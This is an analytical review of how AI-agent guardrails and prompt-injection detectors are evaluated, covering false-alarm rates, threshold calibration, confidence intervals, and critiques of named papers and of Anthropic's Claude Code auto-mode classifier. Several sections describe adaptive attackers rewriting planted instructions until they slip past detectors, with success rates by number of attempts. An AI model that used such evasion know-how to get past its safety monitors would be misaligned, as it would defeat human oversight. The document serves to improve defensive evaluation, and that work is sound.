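Most of the false alarms at the default threshold came from legitimate copying. With Sol, the guardrail flagged all 96 replies to requests for a quotation or a reused template, and 2 of the other 96 replies. Half of the test requests called for copying, so the overall false-alarm rate was 51%. If only 10% of requests called for copying, the rate would be about 12%. A paper should therefore state its mix of tasks next to the false-alarm rate.

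Catch rates change with the data too. With Jev's threshold at 0.5, the chatbot answered 2 of 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of blunt requests, but 15 of 200 from XSTest, whose unsafe prompts are worded much like harmless ones. The 95% intervals are 0.1% to 1.4% and 4.6% to 12.0%, so chance can't explain the gap. Jev's average score was 0.98 on AdvBench and 0.87 on XSTest. Raising the threshold let through many more XSTest prompts but hardly affected AdvBench. A researcher who tested only on AdvBench could conclude that the threshold barely matters.

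Even a large calibration set doesn't help if its prompts differ in kind from the inputs the guardrail will screen. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested text guardrails on instructions to a simulated kitchen robot. In the harmful instructions, the task is ordinary, such as turning on the stove, and only the stated reason makes it harmful. They first set each guardrail's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chatbot prompts. At those thresholds, no guardrail flagged any of the 51 harmless robot instructions, but WildGuard also missed every instruction that stated the harm as a fact, for example that the cat sits on the stove and the heat will burn its paws. When they reset the threshold using harmless robot instructions, WildGuard caught 53% of those same harmful instructions.

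Attackers are a harder case because they can change the data on purpose. Cognetti and Krishnamachari cite research in which adaptive attacks still succeeded against multi-stage safeguards. Collecting more fixed attacks makes the estimated miss rate more precise, but the estimate stays too low. To estimate the risk, a team has to let attackers adapt to the frozen guardrail. False-alarm rates are less affected because ordinary users aren't trying to trigger the guardrail.

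### How much data a low false-alarm rate needs

A guardrail that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false-alarm rate well above zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent harmless actions is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives an upper bound on *f* of roughly 3 ÷ *n*, a result often called the rule of three.

| False-alarm rate to rule out | Harmless actions needed, with no false alarms |
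|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.06% | 4,992 |

The last row is the false-alarm rate that would keep losses to about 3% in tasks with 50 tool outputs, if every false alarm made a task fail. Karne and Balaji report that when a guardrail flagged none of 51 instructions, its true flagging rate could be as high as 7%. The rule of three gives about 6%, which is lower because their figure is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, for which the rule becomes 3.7 ÷ *n*.

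Estimating a false-alarm rate takes more data than ruling out a rate that high. To measure the rate to within half its value, a team needs about 15 false alarms, which takes about 1,500 harmless actions if the rate is 1% and 15,000 if it is 0.1%. Harmless actions are usually easy to collect because any run without an attack supplies some, but actions from similar tasks provide less information than independent ones.

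A threshold also needs a margin for sampling error. Suppose a team has 1,000 harmless calibration actions and sets the threshold to flag exactly 10 of them. The measured rate is 1% by construction, but there is a 58% chance that the true rate is higher. To be at least 95% sure that the true rate is no more than 1%, the team can flag at most four of the 1,000. In general, if the threshold flags *k* of *n* calibration actions, the expected rate on new actions of the same kind is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1).

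Karne and Balaji had far less data for their robot study. They reset their thresholds using 71 harmless instructions and allowed one to be flagged. They describe this as a false-alarm rate of 1.4% (1 ÷ 71), but the expected rate on similar new instructions is 2.8%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 7.6%.

They also show what happens when the threshold flags more of the 71. The table gives the share of harmful runs in which the robot completed the task and the guardrail raised no alarm, for instructions that state the harm as a fact:

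| Harmless instructions flagged | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 71 | 19% | 46% | 85% |
| 2 of 71 | 14% | 31% | 19% |
| 4 of 71 | 11% | 23% | 11% |
| 7 of 71 | 11% | 6% | 0% |

The ranking at a 1.4% false-alarm rate depends here on the score of a single harmless instruction. If Qwen3Guard flags one more, it moves from 85% to 19%, and from last place to second. When it flags seven, it has the best result, but at that threshold it also flags 13 of the 51 harmless instructions in the main experiment, compared with 2 for Llama Guard 3 and 5 for WildGuard.

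Thresholds for the study's activation probes were based on even less data, only 40 to 47 harmless instructions each. With so few, a 1% false-positive limit allows no false positives, so the threshold had to be above the highest harmless score. For one model, that threshold was 0.0009, and the probe then flagged 6 of 10 harmless instructions from a new task. Karne and Balaji call the resulting rates indicative only.

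### Intervals that fit the experiment

For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval, with *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

This interval remains sensible when *p* is 0 or 1, whereas the simpler formula, *p* plus or minus a margin, gives a width of zero. For the two-stage guardrail in Anthropic's coding agent, which missed about nine of 52 real dangerous actions, the interval for the miss rate runs from 9% to 30%.

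The formula gives too narrow an interval if the items are not independent. The robot study has 175 runs at each level of explicitness, but they come from 35 instructions, each tested with five starting layouts of the kitchen. The guardrail reads only the instruction, so its verdict is the same in all five runs. With the chat-based threshold, 87% of the runs where harm was only implied got past Llama Guard 3. Treating the 175 runs as independent gives an interval of 81% to 91%, which is too narrow.

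Karne and Balaji instead use a bootstrap that resamples whole instructions. It draws instructions at random with replacement, keeps all runs of each one, recalculates the rate, and repeats this many times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated rates. Here it runs from 76% to 96%, which is twice as wide as the earlier interval. For agents, the natural unit to resample is usually the task, with all its steps and repeated runs.

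Request templates can affect the uncertainty as much as repeated runs. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged 70 of Luna's 192 legitimate replies, or 36%. The interval is 30% to 43% if the replies are independent, but *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* resamples the 24 request templates and gets 22% to 52%. Some of the extra width comes from the mix of request types, which also varies between resamples.

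Repeated runs are useful for measuring how much a guardrail's own verdicts vary. The reasoning model gpt-oss-safeguard gave scores so close to 1 that the 1% threshold lay within a hundred-millionth of the maximum. Karne and Balaji ran it three times per instruction and took the majority verdict. With one policy prompt, the three runs disagreed on 11 of the 51 bluntly harmful instructions.

When a small calibration set determines the threshold, the interval should also reflect the uncertainty in that choice. A bootstrap can do this if each round resamples both the calibration and test items, sets a new threshold on the calibration items by the same rule, and applies it to the test items. Karne and Balaji did this for their thresholds, which were set on 71 items. Their interval for Qwen3Guard's figure of 85% ran from 5% to 98%, so the experiment hardly constrains it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent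 Propagation* holds its thresholds fixed while resampling, so its intervals apply only to those thresholds and leave out the variation from sampling the calibration items.

Paired comparisons, like that of DreamGuard and TS-Guard, depend only on the items on which the two guardrails disagree. On the unseen email service, *SAFETY SENTRY* gave the right verdict on 169 of 198 actions and Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest baseline, on 160. The separate intervals overlap (80% to 90% and 75% to 86%), but this doesn't settle the matter. Several patterns of disagreement fit the same totals:

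| Only SAFETY SENTRY right | Only Claude right | p-value, two-sided sign test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 actions | 0 actions | 0.004 |
| 15 actions | 6 actions | 0.08 |
| 29 actions | 20 actions | 0.25 |

The published totals aren't enough to tell which pattern occurred, so the lead could be solid or could easily be chance. Releasing the verdict on each action would let anyone check. The 198 actions also come from only 70 tasks, so even the sign test somewhat understates the uncertainty. A bootstrap can account for all of this by redrawing the calibration data, resetting both guardrails' thresholds, redrawing whole tasks, and calculating the difference between the guardrails each time.

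## How do current agent-safety papers report their results?

Recent papers vary widely in how much they report about false alarms, lost completion and the choice of threshold.

Five further papers show much of the range. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains guard models on complete runs of an agent that works with files, a terminal and a browser. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on web pages with planted instructions, most of which a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 detectors on text and images from attacks on web agents. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 models on tool-calling trajectories edited to contain a known risk. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for testing prompt-injection defences on tasks such as answering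 questions and summarising documents.

The table adds nine papers from 2025 and 2026 whose results appear in earlier sections. This is a convenience sample of papers that propose or compare guardrails, so it shows a range of practices but not how common each one is.

| Paper | Measure for dangerous cases | Measure for harmless cases | Settings compared | Size of main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BraveGuard* | Accuracy, catch rate, F1 | None reported separately | One verdict per model, competitors as released | 263 runs per agent model (calculated) |
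| *BrowseSafe++* | F1, attack success rate | False-alarm rate, completion rate | Two thresholds for its own text detector, one setting for each competitor | 18,350 pages, 1,024 agent tasks |
| *WAInjectBench* | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | One setting for most detectors, fixed false-alarm rates for four | 3,698 texts, 2,970 images |
| *TraceSafe* | Share of unsafe traces identified | Share of harmless traces passed | Up to four prompts per model | About 90 traces per category |
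| *PIArena* | Attack success rate | Task performance | Default settings for every defence | Tasks from ten public datasets |
| *Agent Safety from Within* (TACIT) | Macro-F1 | Included in macro-F1 | 0.5 for its own method, released and recalibrated rules for competitors | 1,900 trajectories |
| *HazardAuditor* | Accuracy, catch rate, F1 | Precision | One setting per model | 500 trajectories (ATBench) |
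| *NEXUS* | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | 25 cost weightings, which all selected the same thresholds | 128 plans |
| *AutoDojo* | Attack success rate | Completion rate | One setting per guardrail | 57 tasks, 389 attack cases |
| *DreamGuard* | Share of unsafe cases kept safe | Completion rate | One setting per guardrail | 100 cases |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | Under-ask rate | Over-ask rate | Full sweep for its own method, one setting for each competitor | 1,436 actions |
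| *Passing the Test You Trained On* | Catch rate | False-alarm rate, tasks affected | Default threshold and a 1% false-alarm rate for every detector | 1,872 harmless tool outputs |
| *PromptShield* | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Same false-alarm rates for every detector, set on test data | About 24,000 items |
| *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* | Share of harmful runs missed | False-alarm rate | Same false-alarm limit for every guardrail, set on separate data | 175 runs per level of explicitness |

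### High scores with many false alarms

BraveGuard's headline result is a rise in average accuracy from 38.8% for seven released guard models to 82.4% for three that Feng and colleagues trained. All ten judged the same recorded runs of OpenClaw, a computer-use agent running on GPT-5.5.

The paper reports accuracy, catch rate and F1 but not the false-alarm rate, which readers can calculate from those three figures. The figures are consistent with a test set of 263 runs, of which 195 were dangerous.

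| Guardrail | Accuracy | F1 | Catch rate | False alarms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BraveGuard, Qwen3-Guard-8B version | 83.7% | 89.2% | 91.3% | 26 of 68 (38%) |
| BraveGuard, Llama-Guard-8B version | 82.5% | 88.7% | 92.8% | 32 of 68 (47%) |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 74.1% | 83.0% | 85.1% | 39 of 68 (57%) |
| AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 15 of 68 (22%) |
| Flagging every run | 74.1% | 85.2% | 100% | 68 of 68 (100%) |

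A guardrail that flagged every run would be 74.1% accurate, which accounts for about 35 of the 44 points between the two headline figures. The released models' average is low mainly because four of the seven flagged fewer than 4% of the dangerous runs. Those models were designed for chat. The best released model scored 65.0%.

Even so, the training seems to have helped. When the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Qwen3-Guard-8B version of BraveGuard and AgentDoG-Llama3.1-8B each raised 12 false alarms on 76 safe runs. BraveGuard caught 150 of the 187 dangerous runs and AgentDoG caught 110. We don't know which runs each one missed, but even the least favourable overlap would give a p-value below 0.001 in a sign test. Part of this lead probably comes from BraveGuard's familiarity with the format, because it had trained on OpenClaw runs.

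Accuracy and F1 are also hard to compare between agents, because the share of dangerous runs depends on the model driving the agent. These are the results for the Qwen3-Guard-8B version:

| Model driving the agent | Dangerous runs | False alarms (calculated) | F1 | F1 from flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 195 of 263 | 26 of 68 | 89.2% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 187 of 263 | 12 of 76 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
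| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 244 of 263 | 5 of 19 | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 227 of 263 | 5 of 36 | 92.3% | 92.7% |

The highest F1 is with Gemini, but flagging every run in that test would have scored even higher. The test also provides very little evidence about false alarms because it has only 19 safe runs. PolicyGuardBench, an earlier benchmark by Wen and colleagues, is less skewed, but flagging everything still gives an F1 of about 0.6.

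On R-Judge, a set of 569 agent records, BraveGuard caught 91.2% of the unsafe records and had an accuracy of 57.8%. Together with its F1 score, these figures imply that it also flagged about 80% of the safe records. Feng and colleagues correctly say that this is a better balance than Llama-3.1-8B achieved by flagging nearly everything, but few users would accept either false-alarm rate.

### One setting for each competitor

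Most of these comparisons report each competing guardrail at a single operating point, usually its default. *BrowseSafe++* evaluates its own detector much more carefully. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used calibration pages to set a threshold for each page format before scoring the test set. They also chose a second threshold for a low false-alarm rate and report results at both.

The test set has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, so we can calculate catch rates from the published F1 scores and false-alarm rates. These are the results for pages in Markdown, a plain-text format:

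| Detector | F1 | Catch rate (calculated) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, main threshold | 93.3% | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, second threshold | 90.6% | 83.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra as a judge | 91.3% | 96.7% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge | 84.9% | About 77% | 3.8% |

At the second threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard clearly beats Opus, catching more attacks with fewer false alarms. The comparison with Astra depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. BrowseSafe-Guard has the higher F1, but Astra catches more attacks and flags twice as many clean pages. With an attack on one page in 1,000, Astra would be the better choice only if a miss were at least as bad as about 2,700 false alarms. On HTML pages, BrowseSafe-Guard has lower rates of both misses and false alarms.

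The second threshold would also suit many users better, because at the same base rate the main threshold is the better choice only if a miss is at least as bad as about 630 false alarms. Yet the second threshold appears only in an appendix, while the main results use the one with the higher F1.

BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on 29,500 pairs of pages from the same collection as the test pages, while the judges had only a written policy. How Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected the pages may also inflate catch rates. A page could enter the collection of real-world attacks only if the browser agent's own classifier had flagged it or it matched one of 25 text patterns. Three language models then voted twice each, and a page needed four of the six votes to stay. Attacks that none of these methods recognise are therefore missing from the test.

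Refusals can also change a judge's apparent operating point. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to classify 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. Its false-alarm rate is 6.5% if we leave out the refusals and 23.6% if we count them as flags. *BrowseSafe++* helpfully reports both rates, since the right one depends on what a deployed system would do after a refusal. The higher rate applies if the system would withhold the page.

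Some papers may also reuse operating points from earlier papers without retesting them. On ATBench, *BraveGuard* reports the same accuracy and catch rate as *HazardAuditor* for each of two competitors, AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Identical test set-ups could produce the same figures, but reuse seems at least as likely. Reuse saves work and keeps papers consistent, but it also means that nobody has retuned those competitors.

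BraveGuard's own ATBench figures are slightly inconsistent. If half the trajectories are dangerous, as the other rows imply, its accuracy of 86.4% and catch rate of 95.2% give an F1 of 87.5%, not the published 86.1%. A table of hits, misses and false alarms would have let readers see which figure is wrong.

### Prompts that move the operating point

*TraceSafe* shows how much a judge's operating point depends on its instructions. Chen, Huang and colleagues collected successful tool-calling runs and edited them to introduce 12 kinds of risk, such as a leaked password or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. They asked each model for a safe-or-unsafe verdict, with no further guidance in one test and with definitions of the risks in another.

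They report accuracy on unsafe and harmless traces separately, which makes the effect of the prompt visible. But the unsafe column seems to contain an error. The caption describes it as the average over the 12 risk categories, while for most models in these two tests the number matches an average over 13 categories, including the harmless one. Including the harmless category raises the apparent catch rate of models that rarely flag anything and lowers it for models that flag a lot. For a Llama guard model, the published figure is 19.2% and the average over the 12 risks is 13.6%. For GPT-5 mini, the two figures are 86.4% and 92.1%.

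The next table uses catch rates recalculated from the 12 risk categories.

| Model | Catch rate, no definitions | False-alarm rate, no definitions | Catch rate, with definitions | False-alarm rate, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.1% | 83.0% | 65.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2% | 84.7% | 57.0% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.1% | 61.1% | 91.9% | 78.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.6% | 34.8% | 70.0% | 43.3% |

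The definitions made GPT-5 mini and Qwen flag much less and made Gemini and gpt-oss flag much more. By catch rate alone, GPT-5 mini ranks well above Gemini without the definitions and well below it with them. Gemini's catch rate and false-alarm rate rose by similar amounts, so its change is almost entirely a move along the tradeoff. Qwen improved more clearly, because its false-alarm rate fell by 52 points and its catch rate by 31.

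The yes-or-no results from Chen, Huang and colleagues don't support their conclusion that general-purpose models consistently outperform specialised guardrails on these traces, once both false alarms and missed cases count. Without definitions, the recalculated balanced accuracy ranges from 49.5% to 58.9% for 12 general-purpose models and from 51.3% to 55.6% for six specialised guardrails, compared with 50% for guessing. The general-purpose models mostly flag too much, and the specialised ones mostly flag too little.

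With a third prompt, models sorted traces into five classes, one harmless and four for types of risk. Qwen3-14B identified at least 83% of unsafe traces with a false-alarm rate of about 16%, down from 85.5% with the plain question. That is a large improvement, not just a different operating point. The exact false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from 81 harmless traces, and its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 26%. The prompt also didn't help every model, since Gemini 3 Flash still flagged 58% of harmless traces.

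### Averages over attacks and pages

*WAInjectBench* gives catch rates for each type of attack and false-alarm rates for each type of harmless text, along with the number of samples. PromptArmor, the best single text detector, uses GPT-4o as a judge and caught 27.7% of the malicious texts overall. It caught 109 of 114 planted instructions in one set of web pages but only 2 of 216 fake pop-ups. Its average would be 43% if the eight groups of attacks counted equally. Neither average predicts what it would catch in deployment, where attackers choose the mix of attacks.

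Liu and colleagues also tried combining the five text detectors. Flagging a text when any detector flags it raises the catch rate from PromptArmor's 27.7% to 30.8%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1.7%. Requiring a majority removes all false alarms in the test but lowers the catch rate to 5.9%. The any-detector rule is better than PromptArmor alone only if a point of false-alarm rate matters less than about two points of catch rate. If one text in 1,000 is dangerous, a miss would have to be at least about 500 times as bad as a false alarm to meet that condition.

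The paper shows that poor thresholds don't explain the poor results of four detectors that output scores. Their areas under the ROC curve are between 0.52 and 0.61, and at a 5% false-alarm rate they catch between 5% and 14% of attacks, compared with 5% for random guessing. The text gives the fixed false-alarm rates as 0.5%, 1% and 5%, but the table labels them 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The text must be right, because the catch rates rise across the columns and a stricter threshold can't catch more attacks.

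These rates are for single pieces of text, and a web page often contains several. The comments and issue reports in the harmless data come from 120 pages, which average 6.7 texts each. The any-detector rule has a 2.5% false-alarm rate on these texts, and Liu and colleagues estimate that it would wrongly flag 15.5% of pages if errors were independent. Its roughly 20 false alarms could affect at most 17% of the pages, and fewer if several fell on the same page.

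The paper gives one confidence interval, 50% to 71%, for PromptArmor's catch rate of 60.7% (51 of 84 malicious forum posts and issue reports). Elsewhere, it reports a starting catch rate of 70.2% for the same detector and attack, which would be 59 of 84. The two figures may come from separate runs of GPT-4o. If so, one detector's catch rate on the same small test set can vary by about ten points between runs.

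### Completion and the attacker's effort

Detector papers often report only error rates, but *BrowseSafe++* also runs an agent with its detector in place. The agent uses Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, checks each page before the agent reads it. If the detector flags a page, the agent gets a notice that the page was blocked and continues without it.

On 1,024 tasks with no attack, completion fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. The detector flagged about 71 clean pages and the agent completed 68 fewer tasks, so nearly every false alarm seems to have made a task fail, as one would expect when each task depends on one page. The second threshold has a much lower false-alarm rate and would probably have prevented most of these failures, but the researchers didn't test the agent with it.

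The measured safety benefit depends on how many times the attacker can try. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had language models rewrite each attack after every failure, using feedback from the agent's last run.

| Attempts allowed | Attack success without the detector | Attack success with the detector | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% | 66% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% | 24% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% | 10% |

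All three rows describe the same detector at the same threshold. A paper could report only the first row and say that the detector blocks 94.5% of attacked pages and cuts attack success by two thirds, or report only the last row and say that it barely helps. The last row is probably pessimistic for ordinary browsing, because an attacker on the open web may not get detailed feedback or 64 tries at the same task. The first row is too optimistic for anyone an attacker has reason to target.

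The same experiment shows why neither blocking nor task completion is enough to measure safety. In 14 cases, the attack succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, including some where the attacker aimed to disrupt the task. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed files, messages or other data, the agent also completed the user's task.

*PIArena* also uses an adaptive attacker. A language model first rewrites the planted instruction using ten strategies, such as disguising it as an author's note. If all of these fail, the model revises the instruction to be subtler if the defence detected it, or more forceful if the target model did not follow it. Geng and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker is necessary because several defences that looked effective in their original papers did much worse in later evaluations with other attacks and data.

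PIArena lets the attacker rewrite its attacks but runs every defence at its default settings. This is realistic for customers who never change the defaults. The results don't show whether a stricter threshold would have stopped the rewritten attacks, or how much useful work it would have blocked.

PIArena's task-performance scores also depend on whether a defense is a detector or a sanitizer. When a detector flags a document, the system returns a fixed rejection message, so a detector that caught every attack would fail every attacked task. With a sanitizer that removed every attack, the system could still complete those tasks. This difference matters to users, but it comes from how the system responds to a flag, not from how accurately the detector finds attacks. Performance on clean documents better shows the effect of false alarms.

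## What should a fair comparison report?

Researchers could fill many of these gaps without running another experiment. The BraveGuard team, for example, needed its false-alarm counts to calculate accuracy, so it could have printed them. A fair comparison of guardrails should include:

1. The ROC curve of every guardrail that outputs scores, or the Pareto front from trying several prompts or rule sets if it doesn't. Readers can then look up the setting they would use themselves.
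2. One operating point per guardrail, chosen by a rule that the researchers wrote down before the test. Users have to set a threshold without knowing the answers, so this is closest to what they will get.
3. Results for all guardrails at the same false-alarm rates or the same loss of completion, because a stricter setting can otherwise look like a better detector.
4. The expected cost over a stated range of base rates and prices for a miss, because the best guardrail for a bank may be a poor choice for a coding assistant.
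5. The share of harmless tasks the agent completes with the guardrail running, because false-alarm rates don't show how often the agent recovers from a block.
6. The same measures with no guardrail and with a guardrail that blocks everything, because a low attack success rate may come from a careful agent or from indiscriminate blocking.
7. The count behind each rate, with an interval that allows for related items. Readers can use the counts to calculate measures the paper left out, and the intervals to judge whether a lead could be luck.
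8. The score, verdict and true label of every test item, so that other researchers can move the thresholds, run paired tests and find mistakes.
9. The prompts, model versions and labelling rules, because changing any of them can change the error rates.

If a team can do only one of these things, it should release the scores and labels, because other researchers can calculate most of the rest from them. The main exception is task completion. Public code and data also let others find errors, as *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* did by recalculating published false-alarm rates.

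Akinrele and Gowda use matched false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. A comparison for agents that make hundreds of calls per task also needs a lower rate, such as 0.1%.

Model versions matter because a guardrail threshold that suits one version may not suit the next. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies guardrails that keep their old threshold after developers update the underlying language model. It counts a guardrail as damaged if the update at least doubles its false-alarm rate or cuts it by at least half. A drop in false alarms can mean that the guardrail has become more lenient and misses more attacks.

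### A model report for guardrails A and B

Suppose researchers set the thresholds of two guardrails, A and B, so that each flags 1% of the harmless actions in a calibration set. They then test both guardrails on a separate set of 1,000 dangerous and 10,000 harmless actions, and run an agent on 500 harmless tasks. The share of harmless test actions flagged would normally differ a little from 1%, but this example uses exactly 1% for simplicity.

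| | A | B | No guardrail | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged, of 10,000 | 100 (0.8–1.2%) | 100 (0.8–1.2%) | 0 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous actions caught, of 1,000 | 600 (57–63%) | 300 (27–33%) | 0 | 1,000 |
| Harmless tasks completed, of 500 | 421 (81–87%) | 438 (84–90%) | 450 (87–92%) | 5 |
| Cost if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 9.99 |
| Cost if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

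The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated as if the items were independent. The costs are calculated for a setting where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and scaled so that the better trivial policy has a cost of 1.

At this operating point, A catches twice as many dangerous actions and has the lower cost at both prices. The agent completes 17 more tasks with B even though the false-alarm rates are equal, which could happen if B's false alarms fall in fewer tasks. Because both guardrails ran on the same tasks, the report should add a paired test to show whether chance could explain the difference.

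The fixed operating point would mislead a user for whom misses are very harmful, so the report also needs results for the full range of settings. The next table shows which setting of each guardrail has the lowest expected loss, depending on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

| False-alarm rate | A's catch rate | Price of a miss at which A should use this setting | B's catch rate | Price of a miss at which B should use this setting |
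|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 10–50 | 20% | 25–50 |
| 1% | 60% | 50–270 | 30% | 50–100 |
| 5% | 75% | 270–1,000 | 70% | 100–250 |
| 10% | 80% | 1,000–2,000 | 90% | 250–1,400 |
| 20% | 85% | 2,000–5,300 | 97% | 1,400–26,600 |

Having no guardrail is better below these ranges, and blocking everything is better above them. B overtakes A at a weight of about 333, so a user who sets the weight at 1,000 should choose B at its 10% setting, even though A did better at the operating point fixed in advance.

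The whole report takes two tables and a few sentences. The researchers would publish the 11,000 scores and labels separately, along with the record of each task.

### Which published scores belong in the same column?

Most readers compare guardrails using scores from several papers, which may not measure the same thing. Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by Mozilla, tries to prevent bad comparisons in any-guardrail, a software library that runs many guardrails through a common interface. The library includes a registry of benchmark scores. According to its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they match on all of the following:

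- the revision of the dataset
- the rule that turns the dataset's labels into "dangerous" and "harmless"
- the metric
- the threshold policy
- the test software

The software enforces this rule when it builds the tables. For example, an F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 can't share a column with an F1 score at the best threshold found afterwards. Scores from two revisions of ToxicChat, a set of chatbot conversations, also go in separate columns. A missing score appears as a dash, not a zero. Each entry records whether the number came from a publication or from Mozilla.ai's own tests, and flags guardrails trained on the dataset.

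These rules would have caught several of the problems in earlier sections, but they don't require guardrails to be compared at the same false-alarm rate. Two guardrails that both use their own built-in verdicts can match on all five points even if one flags far more harmless items than the other. Mozilla.ai could fix this within the existing rules by adding a threshold policy such as "1% false alarms".

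The entry for *gpt-oss-safeguard*, an OpenAI model that checks text against a written policy, lists F1 scores on four content-safety datasets and false-alarm rates on two others (10% on XSTest and 43.9% on OR-Bench). No dataset has both a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, so readers can't work out an operating point. The entry also lists every dataset revision as "unspecified", so two scores could match even if they came from different versions of the data.

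The entry also omits sample sizes. The OR-Bench false-alarm rate of 0.438596 could be 25 false alarms on 57 prompts or 125 on 285. The 95% interval would be 32% to 57% with 57 prompts and 38% to 50% with 285.

### What Anthropic has published about auto mode

The two-stage classifier from earlier sections approves or blocks actions for the user in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic described the system in March 2026 and made it the default on several subscription plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new terminal sessions on every plan have started in auto mode since version 2.1.283.

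In March, Anthropic reported false alarm and miss rates at two settings, which is more than many research papers report. Adding a slower check to its fast filter cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on 52 real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, these figures imply that the fast filter alone is better only when a miss is at least as bad as about 780 false alarms.

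A miss could easily be that bad, because a false alarm in auto mode usually just makes the agent retry once. But auto mode also stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after an average of about 235 checked calls with the fast filter alone, or about 5,000 with both stages.

The March report gives percentages without counts, and 6.6% of 52 actions is 3.4 actions, so that figure can't be a simple count from one run. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on the same 52 actions, so the filter's reported miss rate is probably too low. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

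Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the August post, describes much larger tests but reports less about false alarms. In the main experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused the agent's actions. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

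Anthropic also published the paired results. Auto mode caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers caught 6 that auto mode missed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943.

The post gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode or the testers on the ordinary prompts in these sessions. A guardrail that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Auto mode's lead over the testers is probably too large to come from strictness alone, since a guardrail that blocked at random would have to stop 89% of harmless actions to match auto mode. But without a false-alarm rate, we can't compare this result with those of other guardrails or tell whether the August version is stricter than the March one. Anthropic could measure this rate by running the classifier on the ordinary prompts,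 since some sessions had more than 50 of them.

The testers may also have been less careful than people working on their own code. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's results, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

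For prompt injection, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With permission checks off, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced every attempt. The models therefore resisted almost all of the attacks on their own, which left very few for auto mode to stop.

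The same test included OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Its automatic reviewer lowered attack success from 19.03% (137 of 720) to 5.83% (42 of 720). Claude Code had the safer result overall, but Codex's reviewer made a much larger measured difference. Readers can't rank the two guardrails by final attack success when the underlying agents differ this much.

The zero success rate is also less precise than one from 720 independent attempts, because the attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar results. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would rule out true success rates above about 0.4%, while zero in 72 would rule out only rates above about 4%. The attackers had optimised their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to auto mode. Anthropic reports no completion rate or false-alarm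 rate for this test.

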